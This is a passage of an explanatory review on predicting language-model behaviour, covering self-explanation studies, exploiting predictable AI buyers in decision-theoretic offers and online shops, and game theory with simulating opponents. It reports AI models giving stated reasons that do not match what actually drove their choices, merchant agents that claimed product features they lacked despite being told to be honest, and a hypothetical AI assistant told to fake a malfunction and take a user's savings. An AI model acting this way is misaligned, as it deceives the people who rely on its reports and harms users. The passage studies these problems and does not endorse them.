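The benefit also depended on who was reading the explanation. This table averages over the targets, although the last two predictors judged a smaller sample of cases:

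| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

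A false change is a forecast that the target's decision will change when it stays the same. Without an explanation, the weaker predictors made this error in 30% to 39% of the cases where the decision stayed the same, so the explanation helped partly by stopping them from overreacting to a small edit. A predictor that always forecasts "no change" never makes this error, but it misses every real change.

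Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them. Switching to a better predictor may therefore improve forecasts as much as providing explanations.

NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where the explanations of some small models made forecasts worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

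In 6% to 9% of cases for most of the models, and 15% for the smallest, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors might have been wrong without them too. The target model's stated confidence can give some warning that an explanation is less useful. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 17 points when the model's stated confidence was high and 9 points when it was medium.

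### Another model's reasons

Any sensible explanation might help by reminding the predictor which facts matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision.

| Target family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
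| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The target's own explanation was better in every family, but the substitute kept 88% to 95% of the benefit. With accuracy of about 72% before any explanation, the difference in accuracy is roughly 0.5 to just over 1 percentage point.

The difference was larger in some individual cases. In one, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's also cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed when her record was changed to give her more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors were right when given the target's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

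The researchers take the difference as evidence of privileged access, but the other models were explaining their own decisions and had never seen the target's record. An outsider who knew that GPT-5.2 usually gives a lot of weight to time at the company might have written an equally useful explanation.

### No gain on unexpected behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that is harder to explain. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, pick out unexpected behaviour. This second model then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

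Given a short piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 runs. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

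The predictor had to say whether a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The researchers counted a change of at least 50 percentage points as a yes and a change of 15 or less as a no, and excluded changes in between. The "no" cases were also plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

Two target models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, explained their own behaviour. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation with or without the explanation. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either target.

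Karvonen and colleagues next trained each target to explain its own behavior, using 20,000 to 35,000 of the investigator's explanations. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently proposed specific causes that were often wrong, while the strong predictors could already forecast well from the conversation alone.

Claude Opus 4.8 also did no better with tools for reading a model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. It could call one of three such tools up to five times per forecast. One tool described the activity in ordinary language, but its descriptions explicitly linked a cause to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed that behaviour.

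In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer the yes-or-no question directly. Each model learned from about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour, and also from the other's examples. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. The experiment involved no explanations, so the result doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. It does conflict with earlier work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models on a narrower task.

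### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model can't be the whole reason, because Qwen3-8B was a target in both studies. On the structured cases, its explanations raised accuracy from 72% to 80%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks made the difference, and the designs differ in several ways that support this:

- **The possible causes.** A medical record has about a dozen named fields, and an explanation can list the important ones. In a long conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause, including one that the model never mentions.
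- **The choice of cases.** Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary decisions. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour, which a model is probably less able to explain.
- **What the predictor already knows.** In the structured cases, the predictor without an explanation sees only the target's decision. In the conversations, it sees the full reply, which may already show some of the reasoning.
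- **When the model explains itself.** On the structured cases, the target gave its explanation together with its decision. In the conversations, it answered a later question about why it had behaved as it did.
- **Reasoning.** Karvonen and colleagues ran the explaining models with reasoning switched off, while most of the models on the structured cases could reason first.

The differences between subjects also suggest that NSG depends on the task. On questions about social bias, Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main test. NSG also fell as the altered records differed from the originals in more fields.

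A plausible reason can be worse than none if it leads the predictor to ignore the real cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and in its reasoning it cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. A predictor who believed the stated reason would have expected the model to keep choosing it.

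### More confidence than accuracy

Explanations may help human predictors less than they help model predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers first saw GPT-4's answer to a related question, then saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation added.

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% over 700 forecasts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations helped when they included a rule that applied directly to the new question, but a persuasive detail could mislead. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and drew the wrong conclusion from it about how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

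Model predictors' scores rose much more, by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong forecast. In one set of questions, GPT-3.5's score rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it read GPT-4's reasoning, mostly because it guessed more often, on 91% of questions instead of 57%. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its scores would have been about 69% and 85%, which is half the improvement.

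The form of the explanation also matters, but its effect varies between tests. In a later experiment on questions about short passages, Hong and Roth (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning improved exact forecasts by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that Qwen 3 models' short explanations were more useful than their full reasoning.

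The passages may explain this. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention the office the new question asked about, which made it easy to forecast that the target would decline to answer. Llama's reasoning improved forecasts of Llama's own answers by an average of 24 points and forecasts of other models' answers by an average of 18, so much of its value was information about the passage rather than about Llama.

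### Predictors that answer the question themselves

A predictor can also do well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%.

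Predictors scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the category names. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations usually changed little. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly solved the classification task themselves, but say their results don't rule out that the predictors used the explanations.

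Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" created a different problem. The highest-scoring explanation then only identified the category each label stood for and did not describe how the classifier worked.

These results come from simple classifiers rather than chat models that explain themselves, but they show why a high score with an explanation means little on its own. NSG avoids part of the problem by subtracting the same predictor's score without the explanation. But it can't distinguish an explanation that describes the target from one that only helps the predictor solve the task, so the comparison with another model's explanation is important.

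### One query, then a cheaper reader

This method needs one run of the target to get a decision and an explanation. A cheaper model can then make each forecast. Take the earlier example of a 500-token prompt and 5,000 reasoning tokens, with generated tokens costing five times as much as prompt tokens. The explanations in a comparison by Mayne and colleagues averaged 135 words, or about 180 tokens. Suppose the cheaper model charges a tenth of the target's price and answers immediately after reading both cases and the explanation. In units of one of the target's prompt tokens, the costs are:

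| Step | Target reasons first | Target answers immediately |
|---|---|---|
| One decision with an explanation | 26,400 | 1,400 |
| Each forecast by the cheaper model | 120 | 120 |
| Running the target on an altered case instead | 25,500 | 500 |

For a single altered case, running the target directly is cheaper and more accurate than forecasting its decision from an explanation. For Qwen3-32B on the structured cases, the estimated limit of 94% implies that a single rerun would match the target's decision 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a forecast from its explanation. Using the explanation saves money from the second altered case onward if the target reasons at length, and from the fourth onward if it answers immediately.

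If the decision and explanation already exist, for instance in a letter refusing a loan, each forecast requires only 120. Someone who can't query the target can also use the method.

A predictor who expects the same behaviour to recur could pay to test its causes rather than rely on the model's own account of its reasons. The investigations by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2 each with Claude Opus as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. Testing requires many runs of the target model, but it measures the effects of the possible causes.

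## A seller who profits from predicting a buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a trade, called the adversarial offer, in which a seller's income depends on how well she predicts a buyer. The buyer may take one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to take. Both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no random device that she couldn't predict.

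If the buyer takes a box, there is a 75% chance that it is empty and a 25% chance that it holds $3. On average he gets $0.75 for his dollar, and the seller keeps $0.25.

### Why a causal decision theorist buys

Evidential decision theory rates an option by what the buyer should expect on learning that he has chosen it. Taking either box would be evidence that it is empty, so under this theory he should decline to buy. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can cause. The money is already in the boxes, so the buyer estimates how likely each box is to hold $3 without treating his own choice as evidence.

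The buyer will expect at least one box to be worth more than its price. He assigns probability p₁ to the seller having predicted that he would take box 1, p₂ to her having predicted box 2, and p₀ to her having predicted neither. In his view, then, box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 50% or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least $0.50.

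Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. He regrets the purchase but buys again, because the same calculation applies to the next offer. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a causal decision theorist who loses every round of a game but keeps playing because he ignores his opponent's model of him.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also give a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to decline on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats his Tuesday choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would have cost him nothing.

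They consider the offer a devastating counterexample to the orthodox form of the theory, but some modified forms do better. A buyer who judges each box by the worst of several sets of probabilities would decline the offer. A buyer who follows on Tuesday the plan he would have chosen on Monday avoids the $0.20 fee, but he still loses money on the simple offer, which involves only one decision.

### What accuracy earns

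Let a be the seller's accuracy, meaning the probability that the box the buyer takes is empty. She collects $1 and pays out $3 with probability 1 − a, so her average gain per sale is

1 − 3(1 − a) = 3a − 2

Each percentage point of accuracy is worth three cents, and she needs to be right more than two-thirds of the time to make money.

A smaller prize lowers that threshold. With a prize of X dollars, the seller's gain is 1 − X(1 − a). The prize has to be more than $2 to attract the buyer, because he may think that even the better box has only a 50% chance of holding it. At 75% accuracy, any prize between $2 and $4 attracts him and makes money for the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some prize will work at any accuracy above 50%.

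| Accuracy | Gain per sale, $3 prize | Gain per sale, $2.10 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$0.50 | −$0.05 |
| 58% | −$0.26 | $0.12 |
| 70% | $0.10 | $0.37 |
| 75% | $0.25 | $0.48 |
| 95% | $0.85 | $0.90 |

Suppose the buyer is a model that takes box 1 in 70% of runs and box 2 in the rest. With the $3 prize, a seller who always predicts box 1 earns $0.10 per sale on average. A seller who reruns the model once and predicts the same choice is right only 58% of the time, and loses an average of $0.26 per sale before counting the cost of the run.

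A model's choice between two identical boxes may still be predictable, because models have habits. GPT-4o, for example, preferred "A" when two outcomes were close in value. A seller who knew of such a habit could leave the box labelled "A" empty every time, without predicting each choice individually.

A buyer who chooses between the boxes by tossing a fair coin earns $0.50 per purchase on average from the $3 version. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a box, so a buyer can follow the theory without ever tossing one. The seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she expects him to randomize, but a buyer who knows this may stop buying. In their more reliable version, she can see whether he randomizes and empties the boxes if he does. Randomizing then causes a loss, so he chooses a box without randomizing and she can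 predict him again.

A language model's randomness usually comes from sampling at a temperature set by its operator. This randomness protects the buyer only if the seller doesn't have the random seed and the model gives more than one choice a substantial probability.

### What the prediction costs

Let S be the price of a box in dollars, with the prize scaled to match, so that a box for $10 may hold $30. If each prediction costs c, setting up the method costs F, and the seller makes N sales, prediction pays when

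N[S(3a − 2) − c] > F

Suppose the target's provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A full simulation with 10,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens then costs $0.04 + $0.10 = $0.14. Assume that it predicts the buyer's choice 95% of the time, and that a small proxy model does so 75% of the time for $0.002. These accuracies are only for illustration, since agreement rates measured on tool calls don't carry over to a choice between boxes. Without set-up costs, the average profits per sale are:

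| Price of a box | Proxy model, 75% accurate | Full simulation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.0005 | −$0.13 |
| $0.10 | $0.02 | −$0.06 |
| $0.23 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| $1 | $0.25 | $0.71 |
| $100 | $25.00 | $84.86 |

The proxy breaks even at a price of $0.008 and the full simulation at about $0.165. The two earn the same when

S = (0.14 − 0.002) / (3 × (0.95 − 0.75)) = 0.23

The method that costs seventy times as much is better above $0.23. Accuracy matters a little less with the smaller $2.10 prize, so that threshold rises to about $0.33.

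The full simulation has lower set-up costs because it needs no training. If the proxy learns from 1,000 full runs of the target, its training data costs $140. The seller needs about 6,100 sales to recover that at a price of $0.10, but only six at $100. At $0.20, both methods make money, but the seller earns only $0.018 more per sale with the proxy, so she needs about 7,800 sales before it becomes more profitable overall than the full simulation.

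The seller also pays for predictions about buyers who then decline. If only one buyer in ten takes a box, each sale has to cover the cost of ten predictions, and the price at which the full simulation becomes the better choice rises from $0.23 to $2.30.

A seller who relies on repeated runs needs a higher price to make a profit. Suppose she doesn't know which box is preferred by the model that takes box 1 in 70% of runs. She can run it 25 times and predict the majority choice, which costs $3.50 and is right 69.3% of the time. Before the cost of the runs, she earns about $0.08 per dollar of price, so a single sale is profitable only if the price is above about $44. If many buyers use the same model with the same prompt, she pays for the 25 runs only once.

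### Volume, delay and access

For a purchase of more than a few dollars, the token bill is therefore a minor concern. Other limits are likely to matter more.

A seller who is right 75% of the time needs many sales before her profit is reliable. She makes $1 or loses $2 on each sale, so her profit per sale averages $0.25, with a standard deviation of about $1.30. Her expected total profit reaches twice its standard deviation after about 108 independent sales. At 95% accuracy, that takes three sales.

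Sales to copies of the same model aren't independent, though. If a hundred agents run on one model with similar prompts, most of them may take the same box, and a seller who has misjudged that model will lose on nearly every sale. A seller could lose the same way if the developer updates the model and the seller's records come from the old version.

The seller may also lack time for a full simulation. In the adversarial offer, she has a day to make her prediction, but in a live market she may learn what the buyer wants only moments before he chooses. A full simulation takes about as long as his own reasoning, so if both start at once, her prediction comes too late to fill the boxes. She can also lose the sale by responding slowly. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an experiment called Magentic Marketplace, in which shopping agents favoured the first proposal they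 received so strongly that speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did.

Access to the buyer's model and full prompt is the hardest thing for the seller to get. She writes the offer, so she knows that part of the prompt, but she usually doesn't know his budget, his other instructions or even which model he uses. She would need all of this and more to replay his decision exactly. Without it, she would be running a full simulation of a different buyer, and she may predict him better from records of his earlier deals.

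### What rewording a listing earns

Sellers can already profit from predictable choices without predicting any single purchase. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. The agent had to choose one for a typical customer. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines.

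For each category, the researchers ran 200 trials with the products in shuffled positions and recorded each product's market share, meaning how often the agent chose it. They gave these shares to another model, which rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent. They told this model not to invent features or use irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the new description and the same shuffled positions.

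| Buying agent | Average gain in market share | Largest gain reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.69 points | 15.4 points (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.64 points | 21.8 points (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.83 points | 23.6 points (phone case) |

The new text made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of model and category. The average gain for Claude was only about twice its standard error.

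Here the seller predicts a rate over many purchases, so she pays for the trials once and nothing per sale. If each trial cost $0.14, as in the example above, the 400 trials would cost $56. If she made a profit of $1 per item and saw the average gain for GPT-4.1, she would recover the $56 after such agents had made about 1,000 purchases in her category, whichever products they chose.

Allouah and colleagues also measured what other features of a listing are worth. They varied prices, ratings, positions and badges at random and fitted a model that gives each product a score for its appeal. The softmax formula, with T = 1, turns the eight scores into probabilities of being chosen. A product's score adds up the contributions of its features, and price contributes −β · ln(price). A feature that adds b to the appeal therefore lets the seller multiply her price by exp(b/β) without losing market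 share. For Claude, the platform's "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 and β is 1.623, so the price can rise by a factor of exp(0.653), or about 1.92. Their estimates imply these price increases:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
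| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Much of this value would probably go to the platform, which controls the position and the badge, while a seller controls only her text and price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The habits also changed with the model. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

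These experiments don't show that the buyer loses, as the adversarial offer does. The extra sales come from rival sellers, and a clearer description might even help the customer. *Toolflation* (2026) attempts to measure the harm. Its sellers are agents given a neutral instruction to describe real software tools. The researchers can run each tool and check its output, so they can count the questions that buyers fail to get answered because of the sellers' claims. The paper also cites an experiment in which merchant agents told to beat a rival claimed features their product lacked, even when they were also told to be honest.

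*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures each cue's value in money more directly, by changing a product's price until the agent is equally likely to choose it or a rival. The paper also describes ABxLab, an earlier experiment in which varying prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts caused large, predictable shifts in several models' choices.

Sellers can exploit these habits without understanding them. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, a platform adjusts its rankings and sellers adjust their listings by reinforcement learning, which repeats whatever has been profitable before. Each independently learns to exploit the shopping agents' biases.

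### Whether the seller's method matters

The profit formula depends only on the seller's accuracy, but what some decision theories recommend may also depend on how she achieved it. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor's method.

A predictor can sort people into categories, such as philosophy students, and predict that each person will choose what most people in their category chose before. Neal thinks that someone with enough money and a willingness to bend ethical rules could do this today with moderate accuracy. That would be enough for the theories to recommend different choices, because with $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000 once accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

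Neal recommends taking both boxes against such a predictor. He supports this with a simpler case, where the predictor makes one forecast for everybody based on what the majority would do. The opaque box is then full for everyone or empty for everyone, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take only the opaque box.

To be almost always right, he argues, the predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail. If that simulation is conscious, the person deciding can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose they give each possibility a probability of one half, and want the real participant to get the money. Taking only the opaque box costs $1,000 if they are real, but it causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if they are simulated. The average benefit is

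½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box too.

This is a problem for functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as an alternative to both. Under it, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. The theory therefore recommends taking one box when the predictor has an accurate model, but a predictor who uses categories has no such model. If the theory then recommends taking both boxes, Neal says, it loses its main advantage, since its followers will end up as poor as causal decision theorists. If it still recommends one box, it has to treat the agent's decision procedure as also determining what earlier participants did, which he finds extravagant. When the predictor runs a full simulation, functional decision theory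 adds nothing because causal decision theory already gives the same answer.

Neal leaves room for a case in between, where the predictor's model is too accurate to count as a category but not accurate enough to be conscious. Many of the ways to predict a language model may fall there:

| Method | Relation to the target's decision procedure |
|---|---|
| Other models' average behaviour | Doesn't run it; close to prediction by category |
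| Small model trained on the target's choices | Imitates its results by a different computation |
| Target stopped partway through its reasoning | Runs part of it |
| Full simulation | Runs all of it |

Functional decision theory applies most clearly to the full simulation, whether or not anything in it is conscious. It applies less clearly to the small trained model, which may often give the target's answer without doing the target's reasoning.

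Neal sets artificial participants aside. He accepts that a predictor could copy a program, run the copy faster in the same artificial environment and predict the original perfectly. But he doubts that the right decision for a program must also be right for a person, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

### Whether anyone could make the offer

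Neal's argument about simulation doesn't solve the causal decision theorist's problem with the adversarial offer. Suppose the seller simulates the buyer, who again thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated. If he expects his counterpart to decline, buying looks good. He makes $2 if he is real, because both boxes are full, and his choice changes nothing if he is simulated, because the real buyer takes no box. The average is $1, compared with nothing for declining. If he expects his counterpart to take box 1, box 2 looks best, with a profit of $2 whether he is real or simulated. Whichever option he chooses, he has a reason to switch once he assumes that his counterpart chose it too.

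Because of this instability, Neal doubts that anyone could make the offer in practice. His argument uses a related problem called Newcomb insurance, in which people choose one box or two and then bet on whether the predictor was right. Under one way of applying causal decision theory, taking two boxes looks better to a person leaning towards one box, and taking one looks better to a person leaning towards two. Neal imagines someone who keeps pressing a button to switch the choice until a hidden timer ends the deliberation, so the final choice depends on exactly when the time runs out. Predicting it with even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the person, including stray thoughts about dinner. He argues that in such a case, a rule against randomizing amounts to a rule against causal decision theory.

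He suggests that the same may apply to the adversarial offer but doesn't work out the argument. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already considered a similar defence, that a real follower of causal decision theory would be unpredictable. They reply that the buyer could be a deterministic program whose source code the seller knows. The seller could then predict it perfectly however it reasons, and they find it unsatisfactory to conclude that no such program can follow the theory.

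An open-weight model at temperature zero comes close to that program. If its written reasoning switches between boxes twenty times, an exact replay switches at the same points and ends with the same box. Neal's doubt is a stronger objection to methods that use less compute. A small proxy model that skips the reasoning cannot track those switches, and its accuracy could easily fall below the two-thirds that the $3 prize requires. The doubt also applies to full simulation above temperature zero, unless the seller has the seed, because each run may stop switching at a different point.

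## Paying to simulate an opponent

The adversarial offer assumes that the seller always predicts the buyer. In practice she might skip the prediction to save money, and a buyer who suspects this might choose differently. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let a player choose whether to pay for a prediction. They find that cheap simulation can let two parties cooperate when they otherwise couldn't trust each other, but in some games it harms one or both of them.

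### Simulation as an extra move

They start with an ordinary game in which two players choose at the same time, and give one of them, the simulator, an additional action. She pays c, learns the other player's action b, and plays her best response to it. Her payoff is

u₁(best response to b, b) − c

The other player pays nothing and doesn't know whether she simulated him.

In matching pennies, the simplest case, each player chooses heads or tails. The simulator wins $1 from her opponent if the two match and loses $1 if they don't. Without simulation, both should choose heads or tails with equal probability, and the average gain is zero. If she pays c dollars to learn his actual move, she matches it every time and gains 1 − c, so simulation is worth buying at any price below $1. At a price of $0.90, her opponent loses $1, of which she spends $0.90 on the simulation and keeps $0.10.

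Kovařík and colleagues use a larger version in which each player picks a number from 1 to N. With ten numbers, an uninformed simulator loses $0.80 on average, so she should pay up to $1.80 to learn the answer. This maximum price is the value of information:

Σ p(b) · u₁(best response to b, b) − max Σ p(b) · u₁(a, b)

Here p(b) is the probability that the other player chooses b, and the maximum is over her own actions a. The first term is what she would earn on average if she always knew his move, and the second is the most she can earn on average without knowing it. If she simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, the value of information must equal c, because she would always simulate if it were higher and never simulate if it were lower.

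### Alice and the AI assistant

Alice has $100,000 in savings. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that can make a profit of $50,000, which the two would split. But Bobble could instead instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. These are the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
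| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and see what it will do. She still can't simply simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it without checking. But if she never checked, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, each side's behaviour keeps the other indifferent:

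- **Alice's checking.** Bobble earns 25 by cooperating. Defecting earns 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two are equal when she trusts blindly 25/150 of the time, or one time in six, and simulates the other five.
- **Bobble's cheating.** Simulating costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever Bobble defects. The two are equal when Bobble defects 7% of the time.

Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. She still loses her savings about 1.2% of the time, when she trusts Bobble without simulating first and Bobble defects.

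The same reasoning gives the equilibrium at other prices:

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $20,000 | Never; she walks out | At least 20% | $0 | $0 |
| $19,000 | 83% | 19% | $1,250 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 83% | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $1,000 | 83% | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |

As the price falls, Bobble defects less often, while Alice keeps simulating at the same rate because that rate depends only on how tempted Bobble is to steal. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Between a finite number of breakpoints in c, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the other player's changes linearly with c. Bobble therefore gains nothing by lowering the price from $19,000 to $1,000, although it needs the price to be under $20,000.

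The old outcome also remains possible. If simulating Bobble costs $7,000 and Alice believes that Bobble cooperates no more than 28% of the time, simulating isn't worth the money and she walks out. Only paying her to simulate eliminates this equilibrium.

### Who gains from cheap simulation

The main positive result is about what Kovařík and colleagues call generalized trust games, in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first. When the cost of simulation is low enough, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. The proof also assumes that whenever the simulator has two equally good replies, the other player doesn't care which she picks.

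In zero-sum games like matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate an opponent can help the simulator but never the simulated player.

Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. In this game, she picks the row and her payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, her opponent does better with Left whichever row she picks, so she plays Down and gets 2. If he expects her to simulate him, he can play Right. Her best response is then Up, so he gets 2 instead of 1 and she gets 1 instead of 2.

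The ability to simulate an opponent hurts both players if cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people can earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them will then lock his profit behind a four-letter password. His partner would never risk guessing it, because a wrong guess would send her to prison. But if she can simulate his choice of password for less than 100, she will steal the money. He expects this and refuses to start the business.

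In some games, the players do best when simulation has an intermediate price. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password game with a second game that is unfair to the simulator unless she can simulate. She can steal the password if simulation is free and is open to exploitation if it is expensive, and the players end up with nothing in either case. At a price of 101, she can still afford to simulate to guard against exploitation, but she gains nothing by simulating to steal the password. She then simulates a quarter of the time, and the players earn about 100 and 75.

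### How hard the equilibria are to find

Most games are easier to solve when the fee for simulating the opponent is low. If the payoffs have no ties or other special relationships, as is the case with random payoffs, each player randomizes between at most two actions in any equilibrium. A computer can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

Games with ties can be as hard to solve as any game without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation would benefit both players is co-NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every game.

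### Randomness the simulator can't reproduce

These results assume that the simulator, Alice, learns the exact action, including the outcome of any random draw. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), studies the case where she learns only the probabilities. If Bob sends a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating it doesn't help her. If he instead chooses at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, simulating the chosen robot still reveals its move.

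In matching pennies, a robot that tosses its own coin reduces the value of simulation from $1 to nothing. Randomizing can also remove the benefit of simulation in a trust game. In the follow-up's version, cooperation earns each side $20,000, defection moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob, and simulation costs $2,000. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He can safely replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice will still trust it. He can keep lowering the rate to 85%, where her expected profit just covers the $2,000. But once she has simulated, she has already spent that money, and she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or 83.3%. Bob therefore lowers the rate to 83.3%. Alice can no longer recover the cost of simulating, so she walks out, as she would without simulation.

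This result depends on the assumption that the simulator always plays a best response. If Alice could commit to refusing any robot that cooperates less than 90% of the time, the same payoffs would allow an equilibrium in which she earns about $5,800 and Bob earns $28,000. Without that commitment, Bob knows she will accept a robot that cooperates less often.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues extend the negative result to every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The simulated player can punish every other move so harshly that the simulator makes the one he wants, even though it earns her no more than she could have guaranteed herself. She then has no reason to pay for a simulation.

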